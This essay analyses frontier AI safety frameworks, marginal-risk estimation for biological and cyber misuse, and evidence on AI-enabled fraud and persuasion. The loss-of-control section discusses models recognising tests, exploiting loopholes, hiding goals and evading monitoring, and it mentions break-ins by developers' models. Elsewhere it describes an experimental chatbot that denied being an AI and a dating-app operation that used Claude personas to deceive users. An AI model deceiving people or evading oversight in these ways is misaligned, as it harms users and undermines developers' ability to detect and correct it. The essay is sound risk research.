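Anthropic and OpenAI both have thresholds for weapons and automated AI research. Only Anthropic has one for misaligned systems, and only OpenAI has one for cybersecurity. Neither company has a threshold for fraud or job displacement.

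Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In September 2025 it added one for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. This threshold covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, leading to severe harm at scale. An ordinary romance scam would be too small to qualify. Five months earlier, OpenAI had decided that persuasion did not belong among its own severe risks.

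### The case for a short list

The argument for keeping the list short has three premises.

The first is that strong safeguards are expensive, and the people who design them can't do everything at once. The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 alerts the safety, security and research teams together when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. A company can run such a system for rare and very serious events, but if every suspicious message about an overdue invoice set off the same alarm, the teams would soon start to ignore it.

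This is a good reason to respond to fraud differently, but it doesn't show that fraud should have no release condition. The condition could be modest. For example, a developer might agree not to launch a voice-cloning tool until it has a working way to detect repeated impersonation. That would take some engineers' time, but probably wouldn't take any from the people who study pathogens. All the harms do, however, compete for the company's willingness to delay a profitable product.

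The second premise, and the strongest of the three, is that the worst harms cannot be undone. A developer can't learn from an extinction, and planning to learn from a pandemic would be indefensible. It therefore makes sense to put most effort into preventing catastrophes before release and to correct smaller harms afterwards.

It does depend on the developer being able to correct the smaller harms later. The developer can often do this for fraud, at least for future victims, but may not be able to for job losses. Once a company has closed its call centre and reorganised its work around an AI system, withdrawing the model will not bring back the staff, and the company would probably buy a similar model from someone else. Job displacement is therefore closer to the irreversible harms than fraud is, though much less severe than a pandemic.

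The third premise is that other teams cover the rest. OpenAI has usage rules and investigators who look into misuse, so the premise is at least partly true of fraud. It is much less true of job displacement, because the researchers who study it can't delay a release.

Outsiders also have difficulty checking how developers divide these responsibilities. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about the team responsible for the gravest risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026, while OpenAI says the team remains. Outsiders who can't tell whether a company still has its best-known safety team will have even more trouble confirming that a less prominent team is handling the other risks.

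### Persuasion as a test case

Persuasion could stop a release at OpenAI until the company took it off its list of harms. The first version of the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included it alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. A model at the Critical level would be able to persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests, much as a fraudster tries to do. OpenAI could not deploy a model that remained at the High level for persuasion after safeguards.

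OpenAI removed the persuasion category in April 2025. It said that persuasion risks did not fit the framework's criteria, which covered only severe harms as OpenAI had defined them. It also thought that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, and pointed to its support for state laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

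Critics told Fortune at the time that this was a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, said it was strange to downgrade deception while language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, argued that the danger depends on who is persuaded and could be particularly serious for children, people who know little about AI, and people under authoritarian governments.

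A safety researcher outside OpenAI told Fortune that it seemed reasonable for the company to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He thought the risk was hard to test before release and less clearly defined than the risk of a model helping with a chemical weapon or a cyberattack.

The severity argument is consistent, but it depends on OpenAI's choice to measure severity only in deaths, injuries and money. A model that helped someone steal an election would do enormous harm to a country without necessarily killing thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. An election is also difficult to reverse once the winner has taken office. Persuasion might therefore meet the criterion on irremediable harm but not the one on severity.

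OpenAI's point about society-wide solutions is less convincing. Its response to a Critical biological capability includes contributing to better public policy and pandemic preparedness, and its response to High cyber capabilities includes helping to improve cyberdefence policies. Reducing almost any serious risk from AI requires help from outside the company. OpenAI doesn't treat this as a reason to drop release conditions for pathogens, so it needs another reason to drop them for persuasion.

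The difficulty of testing is a better reason. A developer can ask volunteers whether a model changed their minds, but the effect on an election depends on how many people see the messages and what else they hear. Researchers would also have to separate manipulation from ordinary persuasion, such as selling a car or encouraging a friend to see a doctor.

OpenAI still treats deception as dangerous in some cases. One of its research categories, long-range autonomy, covers models that can carry out a plan such as a cyberattack without human direction, including "successful social engineering attacks when needed", which means tricking people into giving away access or information. OpenAI therefore considers a model's ability to fool an employee if it helps the model break into a power company, but has no separate threshold for that ability when a criminal uses it for fraud, such as emptying a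 pensioner's bank account.

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published rules in 2026, when the Frontier Governance Framework listed it as one of four systemic risks. In principle, OpenAI will not deploy a model if the residual risk in any of these categories is unacceptable. But it has defined capability tiers only for the other three, so it has no specific test result for manipulation that would stop a release. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. That may well be right about influence operations, which are easier to see once they have begun.

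The Model Spec is an uncertain substitute for a release condition. Its guidelines can shape how a model behaves in millions of conversations, which a release condition can't do, but OpenAI can still release a model that falls short of them. OpenAI reorganised the Spec in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and human agency, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admitted its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

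### How complete are the frameworks?

Outside researchers have found gaps in how the frameworks handle even catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found in the twelve frameworks would have scored 52%, so companies could have made many of the improvements without devising anything new.

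Almost all the companies failed to say in numbers how much risk they would accept, or to specify which capabilities would make them pause development. They also lacked a systematic way to identify unknown risks. That gap matters most for the harms that the frameworks leave out. A company can defend a short list of harms if it regularly searches for others and explains why it excluded them. Without that search, nobody can tell whether it judged an omitted harm too small or never considered it.

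The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company with a vague document might still behave carefully. Several developers have also revised their frameworks since they were scored. A high score would not show that a framework protected people from fraud or job losses, because a company could set precise limits for pathogens and cyberattacks and follow them without ever considering how its model would affect call-centre jobs.

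## Catastrophic risk: how much danger a model adds

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. A chatbot that explains how to grow cells in a dish adds almost no risk if any textbook explains the same thing. It may add a lot if it can work out why a particular batch of cells keeps dying. The same comparison matters for scams, because criminals ran them long before chatbots existed.

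For an attack that somebody carries out deliberately, a simple formula gives the added harm:

added harm = attempts × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 people a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a new model raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. The model adds 100 × (0.003 − 0.001) = 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If each success killed 1,000 people on average, the model would add an average of 200 deaths a year.

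The model in this example triples the success rate, but 99.7% of attempts still fail. A developer needs to know the number of attempts and the harm per success to judge whether alarm or reassurance is more sensible. The developer also can't learn much from a first year without a successful attack. The model would lower the chance of such a year only from about 90% to 74%, so a year without a successful attack would be the most likely result with or without the model.

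### More attempts and worse attacks

A model may also raise the number of attempts, because some people will only try something difficult if they have help. If attempts in the example rose from 100 to 150, there would be 0.45 successes a year instead of 0.1, an increase of 0.35 due to the model. This effect is probably larger for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because an attacker can use software to target a thousand companies with little more effort than one, while each attempt to make a pathogen takes a laboratory and a lot of time.

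A model can also change how much harm each success causes. An expert who would probably have succeeded anyway might use a model to make something much deadlier, which would barely affect the success rate but could cause many more deaths. The safest method is therefore to estimate the total expected harm with and without the model and take the difference, instead of assuming that only one number changes.

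Safeguards reduce the added harm. If refusals and monitoring stopped 90 of the 100 attackers from getting any useful help, the original model would add 0.02 successes a year instead of 0.2. A developer that tests a model with its refusals removed measures the larger figure and then has to judge how much of that risk its safeguards remove.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they estimate the change in success rate from harmless tasks that need similar skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

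The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests). Participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions or guidance, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

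The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried the gene for a fluorescent protein. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI.

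The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence that AI doesn't help.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

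Multiplying the invented success rate of 0.1% by 1.4 would raise it to 0.14%, which adds 0.04 successes a year for 100 attempts. At the top of the interval, the model would add about 0.16. These estimates assume that the trial's result carries over to a real weapons project, and they could be too high or too low. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the steps together, none of which the trial tested. But a real attacker might be much better at using AI than the trial's participants, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

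A trial of this size could not directly measure a change from 0.1% to 0.3%. By a standard calculation, researchers would need nearly 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it, so they have to study easier tasks and make a judgement about the harder one.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Participants started in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only in the last weeks of the trial. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released much more capable models since then. In the DNA task, the 2025 models often gave participants incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a better model might not make those mistakes. Other obstacles, such as learning manual techniques, may last longer. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because these techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.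 The trial is good evidence of what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't show the most they could do in late 2026. The researchers warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst case.

Developers were more cautious than these results might seem to justify. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Most such tests measure the information a model can provide, and the trial suggests that beginners can't easily use that information in a laboratory. But a company that waited for a trial to prove the danger would have had to release the model before the results came in or delay it for many months.

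### Attacks on a simulated network

Cyberattacks are easier to test because researchers can build a network for a model to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a company's network. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

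A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated network that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on The Last Ones could easily be chance, but the first completion of Cooling Tower is harder to attribute to chance.

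Both networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no staff defending them and lacked common security tools, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI also told the models to attack and gave them network access, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once it was inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

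AISI measured the success rate with the model but did not run a comparison group of attackers without it. The 20-hour estimate gives a rough baseline. Skilled people can already carry out this kind of attack with a couple of days of work. The model may therefore mainly increase the number of attempts, because a criminal group could attack many networks at once without hiring more experts. Taking over one small company's network is also far from a catastrophe, which would require attacks on something like a power grid or on a very large number of companies together.

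The baseline also changes because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. If a hospital fixes a weakness before criminals discover it, the criminals are less likely to succeed, with or without the model. The marginal risk of a cyber model therefore depends partly on who gets access to it first.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 5.5

Developers have to decide whether to release a model even when they can't estimate the values in the formula. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, Anthropic relied on categories and thresholds instead of an estimate of expected harm.

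Anthropic uses two levels to classify a model's ability to help make chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons, and CB-2 covers new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and no improvement in several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Because of these weaknesses, Anthropic thinks Opus 5.5 has limited ability to replace scarce human experts.

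The two findings are reassuring for different reasons. For known weapons, Anthropic relies on safeguards, and it released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological protections as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. For new weapons, it relies on the model not being capable enough, which may change with the next model.

Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 in AI research, but still far from able to replace the company's scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI. The risk of faster AI research affects the formula indirectly, because if AI makes research much faster, more dangerous models will arrive sooner and people will have less time to test them and prepare.

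Anthropic also asked outsiders to test the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that studies how well AI systems work on their own, had access to it for ten business days and tried it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. According to Anthropic, the results of external testing matched its own conclusion.

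METR had a narrower role than an auditor. It worked under an unpaid agreement and wrote the first draft of its summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds or to assess whether the model was aligned. The test supports Anthropic's finding on research speed but provides no evidence about biological weapons.

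Anthropic can also change the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates since the previous report to the thresholds for new weapons and automated AI research. A company may have good reasons to clarify a threshold as it learns more, but a model that stayed below the threshold in September might not have stayed below the earlier one.

The cyber results show why a model's risk with safeguards can differ so much from its risk without them. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop new kinds of attack. However, when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards in customers' versions, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic has temporarily made its cyber filters more cautious, which also blocks more legitimate requests. Much of the protection therefore comes from systems around the model, and would be lost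 if someone stole the model and ran it without them.

### Why loss of control does not fit the formula

The formula works badly for loss of control. There is no human attacker, so it isn't clear what counts as an attempt. A developer could count every task the model performs, but then it would need to know the chance that any one of millions of ordinary tasks ends in disaster. The success rate without the model is zero because there is no model to escape, so the model adds all of the risk and subtracting the baseline changes nothing.

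There is also no record of past AI catastrophes comparable to the decades of flood data that an insurer uses to estimate next year's damage. This is one reason experts give such different probabilities of AI systems escaping human control.

Tests can't easily fill the gap, because models increasingly recognise them and, according to Bengio and colleagues, have become more likely to exploit their loopholes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes new alignment tests with longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, which may be harder for a model to recognise. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model on Anthropic's main set of alignment tests, but Anthropic acknowledges that its testing still has limits.

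Anthropic therefore assesses misalignment through a series of claims. It argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely. It also argues that if something did go wrong, its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in many of the cases it considered. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude is not an independent source on its own safety.

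Such claims can be turned into probabilities and multiplied, but the result is reliable only if the failures are unrelated, and for a deceptive model they probably aren't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has dangerous hidden goals, and monitoring would miss one such model in ten. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of an undetected dangerous model. But a model that could hide its goals during months of testing might also be good at avoiding monitoring. If monitoring missed nine in ten of these models, the chance would be 0.9%, nine times higher.

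Anthropic lists similar weaknesses in its own argument. Its models might have stronger secret abilities, or recognise tests more often, than it believes, and dangerous traits might appear suddenly as models grow. Any of these could make the evidence look reassuring when the risk was high.

Developers have a growing record of smaller incidents, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying a developer's internal incidents and asking whether its training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer trains a model to stop behaving badly, the model may become safer, or it may only stop the bad behavior the developer can see. METR would also examine whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

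This type of evidence leads to a judgement in words rather than a number. In July 2026, Anthropic described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". By September, it rated the overall catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low". The change suggests more concern, but nobody can use either word in the formula or calculate from them how much the risk has grown.

### Choosing the baseline

How much risk a model seems to add also depends on what the developer compares it with. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT, as the baseline for both its High threshold in biology and its "net new" criterion. In the biology trial, the group without AI matches this baseline fairly closely, because the researchers blocked AI tools but allowed search engines, textbooks and videos.

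Comparing each model with the tools available at a fixed date prevents a developer from overlooking a gradual increase in risk. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, the success rate was 0.1% with 2021 tools, and each new model raises it by 0.05 percentage points.

| | Success rate | Successes added a year, compared with the previous model | Successes added a year, compared with 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
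| 2021 tools | 0.10% | – | – |
| First model | 0.15% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fourth model | 0.30% | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Tenth model | 0.60% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

A developer that compared each model with the previous one would approve the tenth as easily as the first, even though the success rate had risen sixfold. If it instead compared each model with 2021 and accepted at most 0.1 additional successes a year, it would stop at the third.

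OpenAI measures AI research against a later date, 2024. A model reaches the High level if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked that year. One way to reach the Critical level is to produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. The fixed date matters here too, because if OpenAI compared its speed with the previous quarter's, research could become five times faster without any single quarter looking unusual.

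There is a reasonable case for a more recent baseline, though, because a developer can't remove an existing danger by withholding a model. If people can download an equally capable model from someone else, withholding this one may protect hardly anybody while denying its benefits to everyone. A current baseline is better for predicting what one release will change, although the 2021 baseline is better for measuring how much danger AI has created overall.

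### When a rival releases a similar model

OpenAI's framework makes some room for a current baseline. When its safety panel judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from comparable models that other companies have released. A separate clause allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. It may do this only if:

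- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change; and
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

The public acknowledgement is useful because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The other two conditions are weaker than they look. OpenAI doesn't define a meaningful increase in risk, and it decides for itself what counts as one. Keeping stronger safeguards than the rival is easy if the rival has none. OpenAI says this condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, but it still lets the least careful company influence how careful the others have to be.

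The main objection is that many small additions can add up to a large risk. If five developers each weakened their safeguards and added 0.04 successful attacks a year, each might call its own contribution negligible, but together they would add 0.2, as much as the model in the first example.

Adding up the figures like this isn't always right, because an attacker may need only one model. If five models offer the same help to the same people, the second adds much less danger than the first, and the fifth may add almost none. The objection is strongest when the models differ, because a request that one model refuses might work on another, and an attacker who loses an account with one company can open one with a competitor.

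The marginal approach can also fail when models are equally capable. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and either model alone would lead to 0.2 extra attacks a year. Withholding just one of them would have changed nothing, because attackers would have used the other. Each company would therefore report a marginal risk of zero, even though the two releases together caused the extra attacks.

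This kind of comparison has already come up in the debate about Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so dangerous that it started an initiative worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. In AISI's first results for The Last Ones, both models finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives the sceptics some support. The similarity might mean that Anthropic exaggerated the danger of its model, but it could equally mean that people underestimated the danger of GPT-5.5.

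One partial solution is to report both the absolute risk from a model and the risk it adds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi explains that Anthropic's regular risk reports are supposed to describe the absolute risk from its models, even when those models add little to the risk from competitors' models. If every developer did this, a government could see that several companies were each contributing to the same large danger while describing their own share as small. The government would still need the power to make them all act, because a company that strengthened its safeguards alone might lose customers without making attacks much less likely.

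## Fraud: many small losses from misuse

Fraud is a clear example of cumulative harm, which is small in each case but large in total. The FBI received 1,008,597 complaints of internet crime in 2025, with losses of nearly $21 billion, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The average loss was about $21,000 per complaint, which is enough to ruin some households but far below developers' severity thresholds.

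A developer has to judge fraud by total losses, which depend on how many people criminals reach, how many of them fall for the scam, and how much each victim loses. A developer can reasonably judge a pathogen by its worst case, because a single event could cause nearly all of the harm. In the worst case for a scam, one person or firm loses everything, and a developer can learn very little from that about whether fraud as a whole is getting worse.

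### How cheap messages change a scam

Suppose a scam works on 0.1% of the people a criminal contacts, and each victim loses $500. The criminal takes in an average of 0.001 × $500 = $0.50 per person contacted. If each contact costs $1 in wages and phone bills, the criminal loses an average of $0.50 per person and will probably give up. If a model cuts the cost to $0.01, the same scam makes an average profit of $0.49 per person.

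The table shows what happens if the criminal spends $10,000 on contacting people.

| Cost per contact | People contacted | Victims | Amount stolen | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 10,000 | 10 | $5,000 | –$5,000 |
| $0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $500,000 | +$490,000 |

The messages are equally persuasive in both rows, and only the number of attempts in the marginal-risk formula changes. If a developer tested whether its model's scams were more convincing than those written by people, it could find no difference and miss a hundredfold increase in victims.

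Lower costs also make less convincing scams profitable. At $1 per contact, a criminal running this scam has to fool one person in 500 to break even, but at $0.01 they only have to fool one in 50,000. They could instead keep fooling one person in 1,000 and break even by taking $10 from each victim, a loss that many people wouldn't bother to report.

Scammers could already send first messages cheaply before chatbots, so AI may save them more money after somebody replies. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers spend weeks befriending someone before steering them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, most of them trafficking survivors. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding targets and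 winning their trust, mostly by typing scripted messages. Senior staff then took over to get the money.

Because these conversations take so much work, the operators drop people who have little money or reply too slowly. If the conversations took almost no work, the operators might have no reason to drop anyone, and the scam could spread to poorer victims.

AI may not yet make this kind of scam cheaper. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour still cost less than paying a developer for automated access to a model, and none described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. The savings are probably larger for phishing, which may need only one message. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when criminals target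 large groups, if they recover the cost of building the system.

### Experiments with phishing and romance scams

Heiding and colleagues also tested whether people would click on links in AI-written emails. They recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, who expected to receive targeted marketing, and randomly divided them into four groups. Of those sent a generic phishing email, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for an email by human experts, 54% for emails that AI researched and wrote by itself, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked and improved.

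The experiment had only about 25 people in each group, too few to show that AI was as good as the experts. The true difference could have been 25 percentage points in either direction. The gap between the generic email and the others is much harder to explain by chance. The experts wrote one email that suited everybody in their group, whereas the AI system looked up each person online and wrote to them about their own projects and interests, which an expert could also do, but not for thousands of people in an afternoon.

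More recent work suggests that these personal details make people less wary. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested phishing emails that AI wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants found these emails less suspicious than real phishing emails collected by the APWG, an industry group. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious people found it (correlation –0.49). However, participants only rated the emails and did not lose any money, and those who saw the AI emails knew slightly less about phishing to begin with.

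A single email is a poor test of romance-baiting, so Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment. They asked volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with each of two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. The volunteers did not know that one partner was an AI system, built with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It made small typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night and denied being an AI if asked. The other partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods.

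On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI partner persuaded 46% of volunteers, and the human partner 18%. Volunteers also reported trusting the AI partner more and sent it most of their messages.

The results are striking, but only 22 people finished the experiment, so the difference in compliance comes down to about six people. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human partners were also not experienced criminals, who would probably have done better. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than transferring your savings, although real scammers do ask for it, because their fake investment platforms often come as apps.

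### Persuading people to give money away

The largest recent experiments on AI persuasion come from the University of Oxford, AISI and other institutions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) covers almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, an AI model or a person tried to change somebody's mind about a British political issue. The AI models were more persuasive than every group of people they faced, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions.

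In the experiment most relevant to fraud, the researchers gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, each person had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 professional fundraisers, or with an AI about an unrelated subject. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the unrelated conversation, talking to a fundraiser raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude raised it by about 21 pence, more than three times as much.

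This shows that a model can change what people do with money in a conversation of about ten minutes, without weeks of friendship or a cloned voice. Much of Claude's advantage over the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher.

The experiment does not show that AI makes scams three times as effective. The participants had signed up for a paid study, and they were giving a real charity part of a £1 bonus, not their own savings. Someone who would donate 60 pence to a children's charity may still refuse a stranger who asks for £6,000. But the experiment could just as easily understate what a criminal with a model could achieve, because a fraudster, unlike the fundraisers, can lie, invent an emergency and keep up the pressure for weeks.

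Other findings from Hackenburg and colleagues are more relevant to fraud. In the political conversations, the number of factual claims a persuader made strongly predicted how persuasive they were, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods, which would presumably help a scammer. Whether they thought they had been lied to had almost no relationship with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

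The AI models' advantage depended on writing a lot, very quickly. They averaged 294 words per message and replied in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An AI running a romance scam has to accept similar limits to pass as human, because people don't instantly send 300 words of statistics to someone they're dating. The system that Gressel and colleagues built wrote 10 to 30 words at a time, so if it was better than a person at winning trust, it must have had some other advantage, such as patience.

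About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on a new donation. This is reassuring about political persuasion but much less so about fraud, because a scammer only needs the victim to believe the story until the payment goes through.

### What developers have caught

In threat reports, AI developers describe criminals who have used their models. The most detailed recent fraud case is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). An app studio based in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as many of the users, while the apps claimed that everyone on them was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people.

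Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and bought coins in the app to pay for more. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, since Claude could do neither. The studio's software generated fake likes and visitors, and tracked which users had started to suspect they were talking to a bot.

Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or almost 170,000 a day. At the debaters' pace of 95 seconds per message, one person could write about 300 in an eight-hour shift, so the studio, which sold coins to lonely people, would have needed more than 500 people at work every day. Shorter messages would have reduced that number, but the wage bill would still have been large for such a business.

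Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used, and passed details of the apps to Apple and Google. It doesn't say how it first noticed the studio or how much money users lost. Most of the accounts came through resellers that buy access in bulk and hide the real customer. Anthropic says its general checks for account abuse often catch such accounts. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had described a romance-scam bot, a store for stolen payment cards and a service that created false identities.

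OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a similar scheme, in which a fake dating agency in Cambodia targeted young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some requests into ChatGPT by hand and used an automated chatbot. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) adds that other accounts posed as law firms and US officials. OpenAI banned the accounts. Its next report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), came out in June and covers political influence campaigns but no scams.

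Most of these criminals seem to have added AI to an existing business. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says one Cambodian network was trying to make its existing work faster and more accurate. Anthropic's dating-app case looks different because the business depended on AI to hold most of its conversations, but Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical.

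People also use ChatGPT to identify scams, up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to OpenAI's own data, reported in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The figure compares numbers of uses, not amounts of money. One criminal's request for a script could lead to hundreds of thefts, while many people who ask about a strange text message would have ignored it anyway.

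### Why nobody knows AI's share of the losses

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was its first with a section on AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Complaints that mentioned AI made up about 2% of all complaints and accounted for $893 million in losses, about 4% of the total. iTnews reports that investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses and $8.6 billion of losses overall.

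AI may have been involved in more than 4% of the losses, because victims often can't tell when it was used. The totals are also incomplete. AARP, which represents older Americans, says they probably cover only a fraction of the true losses.

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues suggest that criminals use AI far more often than victims realise. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all of them said their operations used ChatGPT every day. The insiders were not a random sample of scammers, but their answers are hard to reconcile with the FBI's figures, in which victims of investment scams linked only about 7% of their losses to AI.

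AI does not necessarily cause the scams it is used in. If a scammer uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a message that would have worked anyway, AI adds nothing to the loss. Victims can report the total amount stolen, but that figure does not measure the marginal risk from AI.

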